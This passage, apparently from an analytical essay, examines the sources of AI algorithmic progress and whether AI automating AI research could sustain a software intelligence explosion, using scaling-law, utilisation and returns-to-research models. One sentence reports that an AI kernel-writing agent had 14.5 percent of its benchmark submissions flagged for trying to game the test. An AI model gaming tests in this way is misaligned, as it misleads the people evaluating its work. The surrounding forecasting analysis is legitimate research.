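The other improvement that grew with scale was Chinchilla's better balance between model size and training text. Kaplan's team had advised developers with ten times the computation to use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended raising both about 3.2-fold. With 10²³ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens, while Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives 29 billion parameters and 580 billion tokens.

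The two rules agree fairly well at the modest budgets where Kaplan's team ran its experiments, and they drift apart above that. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching by putting both rules into the loss curve. They used Hoffmann's original constants. The corrected ones roughly halve the gain at large budgets:

| Training computation (FLOP) | Gain with the original constants | Gain with the corrected constants |
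|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10²² | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 | 7.8 |

Developers probably gained less in practice, because they did not fully follow Kaplan's rule. At the budget of DeepMind's Gopher, about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, the rule gives roughly 720 billion parameters, but Gopher had 280 billion. On the corrected curve, Chinchilla's better balance improved on the real Gopher by a factor of about 2.4, and would have improved on a model built by the rule by a factor of about 6. Ho and colleagues had estimated a factor of 2 to 4 for the models of their time.

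### Two changes, most of the gain

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 6,930-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.2-fold a year, in the version of their study presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. On a logarithmic scale, close to 90 percent of this gain comes from improvements that grow with computation. The switch to Transformers and the rebalancing contribute a factor of about 2,700, and everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6.

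An earlier version of the study also gives a total of 21,400 for 2017 to 2025, measured against an LSTM at a compute budget of 2 × 10²³ FLOP, with 91 percent coming from the two changes. That budget follows a trend line through notable models, but the largest runs already used far more. Llama 3 70B, for example, used 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2024.

A later revision lowers the total for 2012 to 2023 to 3,360 and shows that it depends heavily on the extrapolation. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. The two changes supply most of the gain in every case, but the total is known only to within a factor of about ten in either direction.

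This is further from the older estimate than it first appears. Gundlach and colleagues compare their 6,930 with 22,000 and find a roughly threefold gap, which they suggest could come from data, tokenizers and many small inventions. But their figure covers eleven years, while the 22,000 covers nine. Over the same eleven years, the gap is about 13-fold for the ICML total and 28-fold for the revised one.

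Most of the gain depended on growing compute budgets. Forethought notes that if computation had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain from 2017 to 2025 would have been a factor of only 155, mostly from the Transformer, instead of 21,400. The halving time would have been about 13 months instead of 7.

Mixtures of experts may strengthen this conclusion, because their gain also seems to grow with computation. Gundlach and colleagues counted the gain as a constant factor of 2, but a study that Forethought cites puts it at a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP, higher than Tian and colleagues' factor of 7.

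### The case for data

Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on ordinary web text, which barely reflects improvements in training data. Training a model on thousands of worked mathematics problems may make it much better at mathematics without improving its predictions of random web pages.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the progress came from better training data. His main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later model Qwen3. He considers their architectures and training methods practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs vastly better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Developers also pay experts to write problems and solutions, and he puts the yearly revenue of two large suppliers of such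 data, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each.

Millidge admits that he offers little detailed evidence. Qwen3 also trained on more text than Llama 2, so the comparison mixes quality with quantity. Text that targets the benchmarks will also raise scores more than general ability, so the scores overstate some of this progress. As a direct test, he proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same amount of computation.

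*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports the results of that test. The experiment combined seven open training recipes, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, with seven public collections of text from the same years, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text helped as much as using 12 times the computation, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one helped as much as using 3.7 times. These gains average 1.51-fold a year for data and 1.24-fold a year for recipes.

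Here too, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains, which is 44. The 2025 recipe with the 2025 text needed only about 15 times less computation than the 2019 recipe with the 2019 text, barely more than the gain from the newer text alone. Combined efficiency therefore improved 1.57-fold a year, about half the rate that Ho and colleagues found.

The result supports Millidge, but only for small models and one kind of data improvement. Most of the collections are different selections from the same scrape of the web, so the experiment provides little evidence about the synthetic and expert-written text he stresses. Selection probably matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor text. Better recipes probably matter more for large models, where they keep training stable and make long runs possible. A recipe that lets a developer use 100 times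 as much computation can therefore show almost no benefit when tested at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

### What benchmark scores suggest

Recent studies mostly use benchmark scores, which reflect improvements in data and some post-training as well as in learning methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) relates the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models to their training computation, developer and release date. Between early 2023 and late 2024, progress shared by all developers raised scores as much as multiplying training computation by 7.5 would have, or by 3 to 4 a year.

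The differences between developers were larger. Microsoft's models used computation about 60 times more efficiently than those of small developers. Microsoft is known for its Phi models, which are trained largely on synthetic text, and leaving out the computation used to generate that text makes them look more efficient than they are.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance to computation. They estimate that the computation used for the best models grew nearly 5,000-fold, but this compares Llama 2 70B with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. OpenAI had released GPT-4 before Meta released Llama 2, so the actual growth was smaller. Smaller models depended more on better methods. Among major developers, the computation needed to reach a fixed low score on the test fell 50-fold.

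Other estimates vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four of them into a rate of 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. It focuses mainly on the computation needed to run a model rather than to train it. For a fixed score on the science benchmark GPQA, that computation fell about 3.2-fold a year. The highest of these estimates is Anson Ho's for Epoch AI, mentioned earlier, at 10-fold a year with a range from 2 to 50.

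Ho gives a good reason to doubt his own estimate of a tenfold gain each year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be nearly a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier, though the two models are not very different in design. Better data and gains that grow with scale could explain some of that factor, but he isn't sure they explain all of it. A simpler comparison implies a lower rate of 2 to 5 times a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training computation as GPT-3 and scored much higher on MMLU.

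Which factor contributed most depends on where in Ho's range the true rate of software improvement lies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the training computation of the largest models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, computation supplied 59 percent of the growth in effective compute if software improved threefold a year, and 41 percent if it improved tenfold.

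### Chips, budgets and the missing numbers

Better chips explain only a small part of the growth in computation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the number of FLOP a dollar buys grows by about 30 percent a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a sixth of a fivefold annual increase in computation. The rest came from larger budgets, longer runs and any improvement in utilisation.

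Nobody has published a trend for throughput. Byrnes points out that engineers work hard just to keep utilisation steady as chips get faster and clusters grow. If a lab buys more chips and its utilisation falls from 60 to 40 percent, better kernels may bring it back to 60. That would raise throughput by a factor of 1.5, but an outsider would see only more chips and the same utilisation as before.

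Byrnes gives a rough breakdown for Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks. Nanochat costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold reduction might come from a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for faster kernels and similar work, and 8 for better data. He chose these numbers to show that his account could explain the reduction, and did not measure them, so they can't supply the missing estimate for throughput.

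Post-training has no measured yearly rate of improvement either. Anthropic has used threefold a year as an informal estimate, without giving a reason. The estimated tenfold gain from the first reasoning models came from a single change, so it doesn't give a yearly rate.

The throughput row in the table below is therefore empty, and the post-training row has a one-time gain but no yearly rate. The rows overlap and were measured in different ways, so multiplying them would not give total progress.

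| Source of progress | Estimate | Period | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.3 times as many FLOP per dollar each year | 2019–2026 | Moderate |
| Throughput | – | – | – |
| Compute efficiency, at the scale of leading models | 2.1 to 2.2 times a year, mostly from two changes | 2012–2023 | Low, because of the extrapolation |
| Compute efficiency, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.24 times a year | 2019–2025 | Moderate |
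| Data, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.51 times a year | 2019–2025 | Moderate for small models, low for large ones |
| Post-training | About 10 times, once, from reasoning models; yearly rate – | 2024–2025 | Low |

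## Why can bounded speedups not sustain a feedback loop?

A compiler is a program that turns source code into machine instructions, and an optimising compiler makes those instructions run fast. Running an optimising compiler on its own source code produces a faster compiler. But the faster compiler produces the same output as the old one, so a second round changes nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* uses self-optimising compilers as an example of a feedback process that stalls because its output is bounded.

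An AI system that only made training run faster would do better than the compiler, since its developer could use the time saved to train a more capable successor. But the chips' peak rate limits how much time can be saved.

### The utilisation ceiling

Utilisation cannot pass 100 percent. A developer that starts at 40 percent can therefore gain at most a factor of 1/0.4, or 2.5, no matter how capable the AI that writes the kernels is. Suppose the AI closes half of the remaining gap in each round:

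| Round | Utilisation before | Utilisation after | Gain in this round | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 70% | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 70% | 85% | 1.21 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 85% | 92.5% | 1.09 | 2.31 |
| 4 | 92.5% | 96.25% | 1.04 | 2.41 |

Now suppose the first round takes six months and strong feedback makes each later round take half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds would then fit into a year, but the total gain would still be 2.5. Progress would slow along the way, with throughput rising by 9.8 percent a month in the first round and 5.4 percent in the fourth, because the gains shrink faster than the rounds do.

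Some individual kernels are already near the end of this process. When Stashuk and colleagues profiled the forward pass of their attention kernel, the chip's matrix units were busy for about 2,048 of every 2,125 clock cycles. Removing all the remaining idle time would make it only about 3.7 percent faster. Many other kernels have more room. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, scored AI-written kernels against a calculated hardware limit, on a scale where 0.5 matches a reference program and 1.0 reaches the limit. Over 235 problems, NVIDIA's AI agent had a median score of 0.73. (The team also flagged 14.5 percent of the agent's submissions for trying to game the test.)

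Designers of such agents already plan for the slowdown. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a scheduler that stops working on a kernel once that kernel is close enough to its limit, then moves the effort to kernels with more room for improvement.

A whole training run has more room for speedup than its best kernels do, but some of that speedup is hard to achieve. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a run on 64 chips loses about 10 to 15 percent to exchanging data. Splitting a model into four stages on different chips loses another 15 to 25 percent, because some chips wait at the start and end of each batch. The guide's rule of thumb is to aim for more than 40 percent utilisation.

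### What the ceiling is worth in months

A developer could get the same 2.5-fold gain by waiting for its computing budget to grow. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts the growth in training computation for leading language models at fivefold a year. At that rate, a factor of 2.5 takes

$$\frac{\ln 2.5}{\ln 5} \approx 0.57 \text{ years}$$

or about seven months.

The answer depends on the starting utilisation. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts it at 40 to 70 percent for the largest training runs, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21 percent on NVIDIA's recent B300 chips. The answer also depends on whether computation keeps growing fivefold a year. Part of that growth came from longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that their length has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expects this to stop around 2027 because runs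 of more than about nine months make little economic sense. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in computation would fall to about 3.6-fold a year.

| Starting utilisation | Largest possible gain | Months of growth at 5 times a year | Months at 3.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 4.8 | 12 | 15 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 7 | 9 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 3 | 3 |

The gain matters more to a lab whose budget has stopped growing, because the lab would otherwise have to wait for chips to get cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, a 2.5-fold increase takes 2.3 years.

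### Speeding up one part of a run

AI usually speeds up one part of a run at a time, which makes the effect on the whole run smaller. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the new running time. If a part takes a share p of the time and becomes s times as fast, then

$$\frac{\text{new time}}{\text{old time}} = (1-p) + \frac{p}{s}$$

Suppose attention takes 30 percent of a run's time. Making attention twice as fast cuts the total to 0.7 + 0.15, or 85 percent of the old time, so the run is 1.18 times as fast. Making attention ten times as fast makes the run 1.37 times as fast, and making it infinitely fast makes the run only 1.43 times as fast.

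After the tenfold speedup, attention takes 4 percent of the shorter run. A second tenfold speedup would be an equal engineering achievement, but it would make the run only 4 percent faster. To keep speeding up the run, the AI has to work on the other parts, including those it is worse at improving. For DeepSeek-V3, where matrix multiplication takes under half the running time, even infinitely fast multiplication would less than double the speed.

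The law also applies to research. If waiting for training runs takes a third of the time between having an idea and using it in the next model, instant training would shorten that time by a third. The other two-thirds goes to work such as interpreting results, testing the new model and releasing it.

### A growth spurt

Cunningham and colleagues build the same idea into a model of self-improvement. Overall efficiency, A, depends on two processes that are both necessary, and their costs add up:

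$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

AI improves only the second process. As A₂ rises, 1/A₂ shrinks towards zero and A approaches A₁. If both start at 1, the successive doublings look like this:

| A₂ | A | Gain from the latest doubling | Gain in A from a further 1% rise in A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | – | 0.50% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% | 0.33% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.20% |
| 8 | 0.89 | 11% | 0.11% |
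| 16 | 0.94 | 6% | 0.06% |

The last column is the elasticity of A with respect to A₂, and it falls towards zero. Since AI capability depends on A, each improvement to A₂ does less to improve the AI that makes the next one. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. When it ends, A grows only as fast as people improve A₁. If people raise A₁ by 50 percent a year, A also grows by about 50 percent a year.

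A spurt can also end because little room for improvement remains. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel at 50 percent efficiency, which can only double. They expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, as with faster inference, and less with new architectures, which take many resources to test. If so, AI will start with the areas that have the least room for improvement.

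The two-part model works well for two operations in the same training run, because their times add up. But the speedups from kernels and learning methods multiply, so a learning method that halves the FLOP and a kernel that doubles the speed together cut the time to a quarter. Neither makes the other less useful. A loop that improves only kernels therefore stalls because kernel speedups have a low ceiling, even if learning methods never hold it back.

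### Speed and amplification are different things

Faster chips or kernels let a lab do all of its research sooner. That can look like a stronger feedback loop, but Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows that the two are separate in a simple model. Leaving out a delay, the model is

$$\text{rate of progress} = r \times f(x) \times e^{\Phi(x)}$$

Here x is AI capability and r is the basic speed of research, which rises with computation, money and staff. The function f falls as research gets harder, and the last factor grows as better AI makes research more productive. Whether an extra improvement leads to still larger ones depends on a ratio:

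$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here, a is the amount by which better AI could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how quickly research gets harder. Gains amplify if aχ/σ is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

The speed r does not affect the ratio that determines whether gains amplify or fade. Suppose a small advance makes later research 3 percent more productive, while the harder problems that remain make it 2 percent less productive. The ratio of these two effects is 1.5, so gains amplify. Doubling r makes both effects arrive sooner but leaves the ratio at 1.5. If the effects were 1 and 2 percent, the ratio would be 0.5, and faster research would only make the extra gains fade sooner.

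Even when gains amplify, faster research helps only up to a limit, because an improvement must be built into a new model before it can contribute to research. With a ratio of 1.5 and a six-month delay, a small lead could double no more often than about every ten months, even if research speed were unlimited.

Burtsev also considers a frontier X that capability cannot pass with the current research approach. Research then gets harder according to

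$$\sigma = \frac{\beta}{X - x}$$

where β is a constant. With β = 2 and X = 1, σ is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the frontier and 20 when nine tenths of the way there. The benefit from better AI has no such growth in this model, so the ratio eventually falls below 1 and amplification ends.

A feedback loop can matter a great deal before it ends. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the ratio is above 1 only between about 11 and 30 percent of the way to the frontier, and it peaks at about 1.06. Capability still gets 80 percent of the way to the frontier in 25 years, compared with 96 years without feedback. The values behind these results are illustrative, as Burtsev acknowledges, because nobody has measured a, χ or σ.

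Speed and amplification are also not fully separate in practice. Burtsev notes that more computation could raise the ratio, for example by letting a lab test more of the ideas its AI produces. A faster kernel would then strengthen the feedback, but only until the kernel could not be made any faster.

### New chips and new architectures

One objection is that new hardware raises the limit on how fast a kernel can run. The peak rate for 16-bit matrix multiplication is 2.25 times as high on NVIDIA's B200 as on its H100, according to Zadouri and colleagues. Because some other parts of the chip did not speed up, an attention kernel tuned for the H100 leaves much of the B200 idle, and someone has to redesign the kernel.

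Some kernel optimizations lose value with the next chip. Stashuk and colleagues sped up their B200 kernel partly by replacing the slow exponential calculations. The B300 calculates exponentials twice as fast, so by their model the replacement would save less time there.

AI does not yet handle every new chip well. *KernelShift* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on writing kernels for several generations of Arm processors, which are general-purpose processors rather than the chips used to train large models. On established instructions, the best agent's kernels ran 2.74 times as fast as ncnn, a widely used open-source library. The best agent reached only 0.70 times the speed of kernels that Arm's engineers had tuned by hand. On Arm's newer matrix instructions, the agents' kernels were far slower than the experts'. In a separate test on one processor, access to newer instructions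 did not help a smaller model, which reached 1.11 times the reference speed with the oldest set and 1.10 times with the newest.

Suppose AI gets much better at this and raises utilisation from 40 to 80 percent on every new chip, and that each chip has 2.25 times the peak rate of the one before:

| Chip generation | Peak rate | Throughput at 40% | Throughput at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
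| Second | 2.25 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| Third | 5.06 | 2.03 | 4.05 |

With AI, throughput is twice as high in every generation as it would be without AI, but its growth rate is unchanged, at a factor of 2.25 per generation. That growth comes from the chips, and a self-sustaining acceleration can't depend on growth in chips. AI could help design chips too, but that feedback loop would require building factories and data centres, and Epoch AI estimates that a very large data centre takes about two years to build.

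New architectures reopen the gap in a similar way. Lin and colleagues note that one leading model may contain dozens of operations that each need a specialised kernel. A better architecture can run slowly at first because nobody has written good kernels for it, and AI could close that gap in days instead of months. This could speed up progress considerably, but only with a steady supply of better architectures.

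### More AI researchers on the same chips

Faster inference is a more serious objection, because it increases the amount of research. If text generation becomes 2.5 times as fast, the same chips can run 2.5 times as many AI researchers, who may find the next improvement sooner.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) includes this effect in a model where AI has taken over all AI research and the number of chips stays fixed. Research effort depends on the number of AI workers, L, and on the computation for experiments, C:

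$$R = L^{\alpha} C^{1-\alpha}$$

If α is 0.5, running 2.5 times as many workers raises research effort by a factor of √2.5, or about 1.6, because the workers share the same number of experiments. If faster kernels also speed up the experiments by a factor of 2.5, research effort rises by a factor of 2.5. Either gain happens only once unless the extra workers find another improvement, and once the kernels are near their limit, that improvement has to be of a different kind.

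Inference may allow a speedup of more than 2.5 times. Chips generating text often run at very low utilisation, but memory speed often limits them well before their arithmetic units are fully busy. The possible gain is therefore often smaller than the tenfold suggested by the utilisation of under 10 percent in EngGPT2's post-training. In Huang and colleagues' tests of two complete language models, agent-written kernels processed prompts 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast as llama.cpp, a popular program for running models. Much larger savings have come from changing the model, as when DeepSeek shrank its cache.

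A lab can also run more AI researchers by giving them more of its chips. Cunningham and colleagues write that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. This increase is far larger than any kernel could produce, but it is also bounded, because a share cannot exceed 100 percent.

### When many small gains multiply

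Ten improvements of 20 percent multiply to a factor of 6.2, so many bounded gains could together produce a large speedup. Whether they do depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If successive improvements increase speed by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total speedup never exceeds a factor of 2.4. If they increase it by 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, even though each gain is smaller than the last.

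Gains in utilisation belong to the first group, because no number of better kernels can raise utilisation above 100 percent. Other sources of wasted computation have separate limits, and the maximum gains from each multiply together. ServerNews' *Tens of Thousands of NVIDIA Accelerators Stand Idle in Meta's Supercluster* (2026, in Russian) reports that over 11 percent of the chips in Meta's Prometheus cluster have failed or are spares. Putting all of them to work would multiply the cluster's available computation by about 1.12. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic raises the peak rate for matrix multiplication by a factor of at least 4.

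These factors and the 2.5 from utilisation multiply to 11, which equals 18 months of growth in training computation at the current rate. This estimate is generous, since four-bit training speeds up a whole run by much less than a factor of 4 and makes the model slightly worse. Still, 18 months of growth without new chips would be valuable, and would give a developer a large lead if it got there before its competitors. But a developer cannot keep repeating these steps, because numbers that already have four bits can lose at most three more.

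### Learning algorithms have limits too

Better learning algorithms also have a limit, because they cannot reduce the computation needed for a given ability to zero. Any argument that they differ from kernels therefore has to rest on how far each is from its limit, rather than on whether a limit exists.

Forethought estimates that, once AI has fully automated AI research, software could become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times as efficient before reaching its limits. The better-supported part comes from a comparison with people. If the automated researchers took 10²⁸ FLOP to train, Forethought thinks training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. The rest assumes that algorithms and data could be much better than those of the human brain, and Forethought says this part involves a fair amount of guesswork.

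Forethought's model shows why the distance matters. Progress accelerates while the return to research is above 1. The median estimate for the return at the start is 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency lowers it by the same amount until it reaches zero at the limit. The return therefore falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings, whatever their number. The same rule can be applied to a loop that improves only kernels:

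| Distance to the limit | Gain by the time acceleration ends |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times (kernels, from 40% utilisation) | 1.17 times |
| 10⁴ times (human learning) | 4.6 times |
| 10⁶ times (Forethought's low estimate) | 10 times |
| 10¹⁶ times (Forethought's high estimate) | 460 times |

Progress continues after that point but slows down. The straight-line fall in the return is an assumption, and Forethought warns that it could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. If the starting return were below 1, progress would not accelerate in any row, however distant the limit.

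The argument holds up well for kernels because the chips' peak rate is known. On a fixed set of chips, AI that found only throughput gains could speed up computation by at most roughly 2.5 to 5 times, or about 11 times starting from 40 percent of peak if lower precision and the use of idle chips also count. The saved computation might lead to larger gains if it were used for experiments that produced a better learning method. Any acceleration beyond the ceiling would then depend on how many more such methods remained to be found.

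## How strong must the feedback from better learning algorithms be?

Even if thousands of better learning methods remain undiscovered, progress could slow because each one takes much more work to find than the last. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the methods are good enough to run two AI researchers on the same chips.

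If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. The third takes 18 papers, and four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the number of researchers keeps doubling. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

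### When growth speeds up

Economists often describe this with a formula that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general:

$$\text{growth rate of } A = c \times A^{-b} \times E^{m}$$

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, E is research effort (not the irreducible loss), and c is a constant. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, doubling A halves the growth rate from the same effort. The exponent m measures how much extra effort helps. If m is 0.7, doubling the effort gives about 1.6 times the growth rate, because some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work.

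Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that doubling A doubles the research those chips can do. E then rises in proportion to A, so

$$\text{growth rate of } A \propto A^{m-b}$$

Growth speeds up only if m/b, the return to research, is above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(b−m) times as long as the one before. With b = 1, this factor is 0.87 when m = 1.2 and 1.23 when m = 0.7. If the first doubling takes six months, the tenth takes less than two months in the first case and more than three years in the second.

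The return determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not by how much. A return of 0.7 could also come from m = 1 and b = 1.43, in which case each doubling would take 35 percent longer than the last, rather than 23 percent.

Progress that is slowing down can still be fast. Forethought estimates that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of top researchers, which might cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling took one month, with a return of 0.7 and m = 1, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together, the five doublings would produce a roughly 30-fold improvement in under a year. With a return of 3, the four doublings after the first would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

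### How much room is left?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that learning algorithms are very far from their limit. They estimate that language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as people do. They also expect the limit to lie well beyond the brain, which cannot reuse one set of learned connections in many places as a neural network can. If the rules for balancing model size and data also hold for brains, a person would need about 10,000 times as much data as a lifetime provides to make the best use of their brain.

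The figure of 100,000 is the ratio of two uncertain estimates. The smaller, 10²⁴ FLOP, is Ajeya Cotra's estimate of the computation a brain performs by adulthood. The larger, 10²⁹ FLOP, is MacAskill and Moorhouse's projection of the training computation for OpenAI's GPT-6, made before the model existed and assuming that training computation would keep growing at its past rate. If 10²⁷ FLOP were enough to train a model as capable as a person, the ratio would be 1,000.

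The comparison also assumes that the model and the person are equally capable. But a language model learns far more languages and subjects than any one person, so some of its extra computation goes into knowledge that no single person has.

Even an accurate estimate of the gap would not tell us how hard it is to close. The table shows how long it would take to improve efficiency by two different factors if b is 1, the return stays constant and the first doubling takes six months:

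| Return to research | Time to improve 10⁵-fold | Time to improve 10¹⁶-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.5 years | 3.9 years |
| 1.0 | 8.3 years | 27 years |
| 0.7 | 66 years | 136,000 years |

The second factor is Forethought's high estimate of the total room for improvement. With a return of 0.7, that room would be almost irrelevant, because using most of it would take longer than a human lifetime. With a return of 1.2, the extra room would add only five months, although the return would actually fall as the limit approached. Room for improvement is still necessary, as the low ceiling on kernels shows.

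MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of accelerating progress in AI software at roughly even, and do not claim that a large gap guarantees it. They give the example of the Xerox 914 photocopier, which went on sale in 1959 and saved researchers trips to the library. It presumably also helped Xerox's staff design the next photocopier, but this feedback faded almost at once. They also note that progress might level off well before the limit. If it is equally likely to level off after any number of doublings up to a factor of 100,000, the expected number is about eight, or a factor of roughly 300.

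### What past research suggests

If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates for long enough, the return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, show how misleading this shortcut can be when growth is less steady. They studied the open-source chess program Stockfish from 2013 to 2024 and measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, so the shortcut gives a return of 2.4. Fitting Jones's formula to the detailed record instead gave m = 0.39 and b = 0.48, for a return of 0.83. The standard error was 0.15, so a return slightly above 1 is also plausible.

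For four other kinds of software they had only one average rate of progress each, and they used the number of people publishing papers as the measure of effort:

| Software | Median return | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers, which test whether a logical formula can be true | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming, used for planning and allocation | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

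Every median is above 1, but these estimates depend heavily on what the team assumed before seeing the data. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarises the work, gives the most weight to chess because chess has the best data. It also points out that the image-recognition figure measures the computation needed for training, and the reinforcement-learning figure measures the amount of experience needed. The feedback loop in Jones's formula depends instead on how much research a fixed set of chips can do.

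Forethought starts from the image-recognition estimate. Better training methods multiply with other gains, such as fine-tuning and faster text generation, which might raise the return by up to a factor of two. New abilities that efficiency data do not capture might plausibly double it again. These adjustments give a best guess of about 1 to 4. Forethought then lowers this to between 0.5 and 2, because computation was growing during past research, and people might have discovered less without that growth. The adjustments are judgments rather than measurements, and the final range includes both acceleration and slowdown.

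For language models themselves, Tadepalli cites a 2025 estimate by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that puts the return at 1.89, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the existing evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, but concludes that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. That conclusion is a reasonable reading of the medians, but the chess result makes it far from certain.

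### One number for two kinds of gain

Jones's formula, like effective compute, does not distinguish a faster kernel from a better learning method. The chess data also mix the two, since Stockfish plays better when it examines positions faster and when it evaluates them more accurately. Its largest improvement, in 2020, came from adding a small neural network to evaluate positions.

An average over both kinds of gain can be a poor guide to the future. Suppose A triples every year because kernels become 1.3 times as fast and learning methods 2.3 times as efficient. If research effort also triples every year, the return is 1. When the kernels reach their ceiling, only the growth from learning methods is left, and the return falls to

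$$\frac{\ln 2.3}{\ln 3} \approx 0.76$$

If the two contributions were swapped, the return would fall to 0.24. The lab could move its kernel researchers to learning methods, but that would help only once.

Tadepalli divides progress differently, into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a chip produces on those tasks, so it includes faster kernels, models that need less compute, and better work on the same task. Each has its own return, and both returns must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Improving capability alone forces the lab to spread the same chips over more and more tasks.

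Tadepalli infers growth in capability from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and estimates that each doubling of that length automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. The resulting return on capability is 3.45, with a 95 percent range from 0.60 to 8.22. The return on efficiency is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of simulations, and the return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 percent.

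Tadepalli warns against treating the 49 percent as the probability of an intelligence explosion, partly because the model leaves out computation for experiments. The estimate of the efficiency return also comes from dividing two growth rates, a method that failed for chess. If the estimates are roughly right, however, AI is gaining new abilities fast enough, and the harder problem is getting more research out of each chip, which faster kernels can do only to a limited extent.

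### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

AI does not yet do all AI research, so research effort does not double whenever A doubles. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues therefore split the feedback into three factors, which must multiply to more than 1 for a self-sustaining acceleration:

$$\text{return to research} \times \frac{\text{rise in research effort}}{\text{point of capability}} \times \frac{\text{points of capability}}{\text{rise in } A} > 1$$

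They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the rises in effort and in A on a logarithmic scale. They set the return to research at 1 because A and research effort had each roughly tripled every year. The last factor is about 6.5, which is the same slope as 4.5 points per doubling. They had almost no direct evidence for the middle factor, so they calculated how large it would have to be:

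$$\frac{1}{1 \times 6.5} \approx 0.15$$

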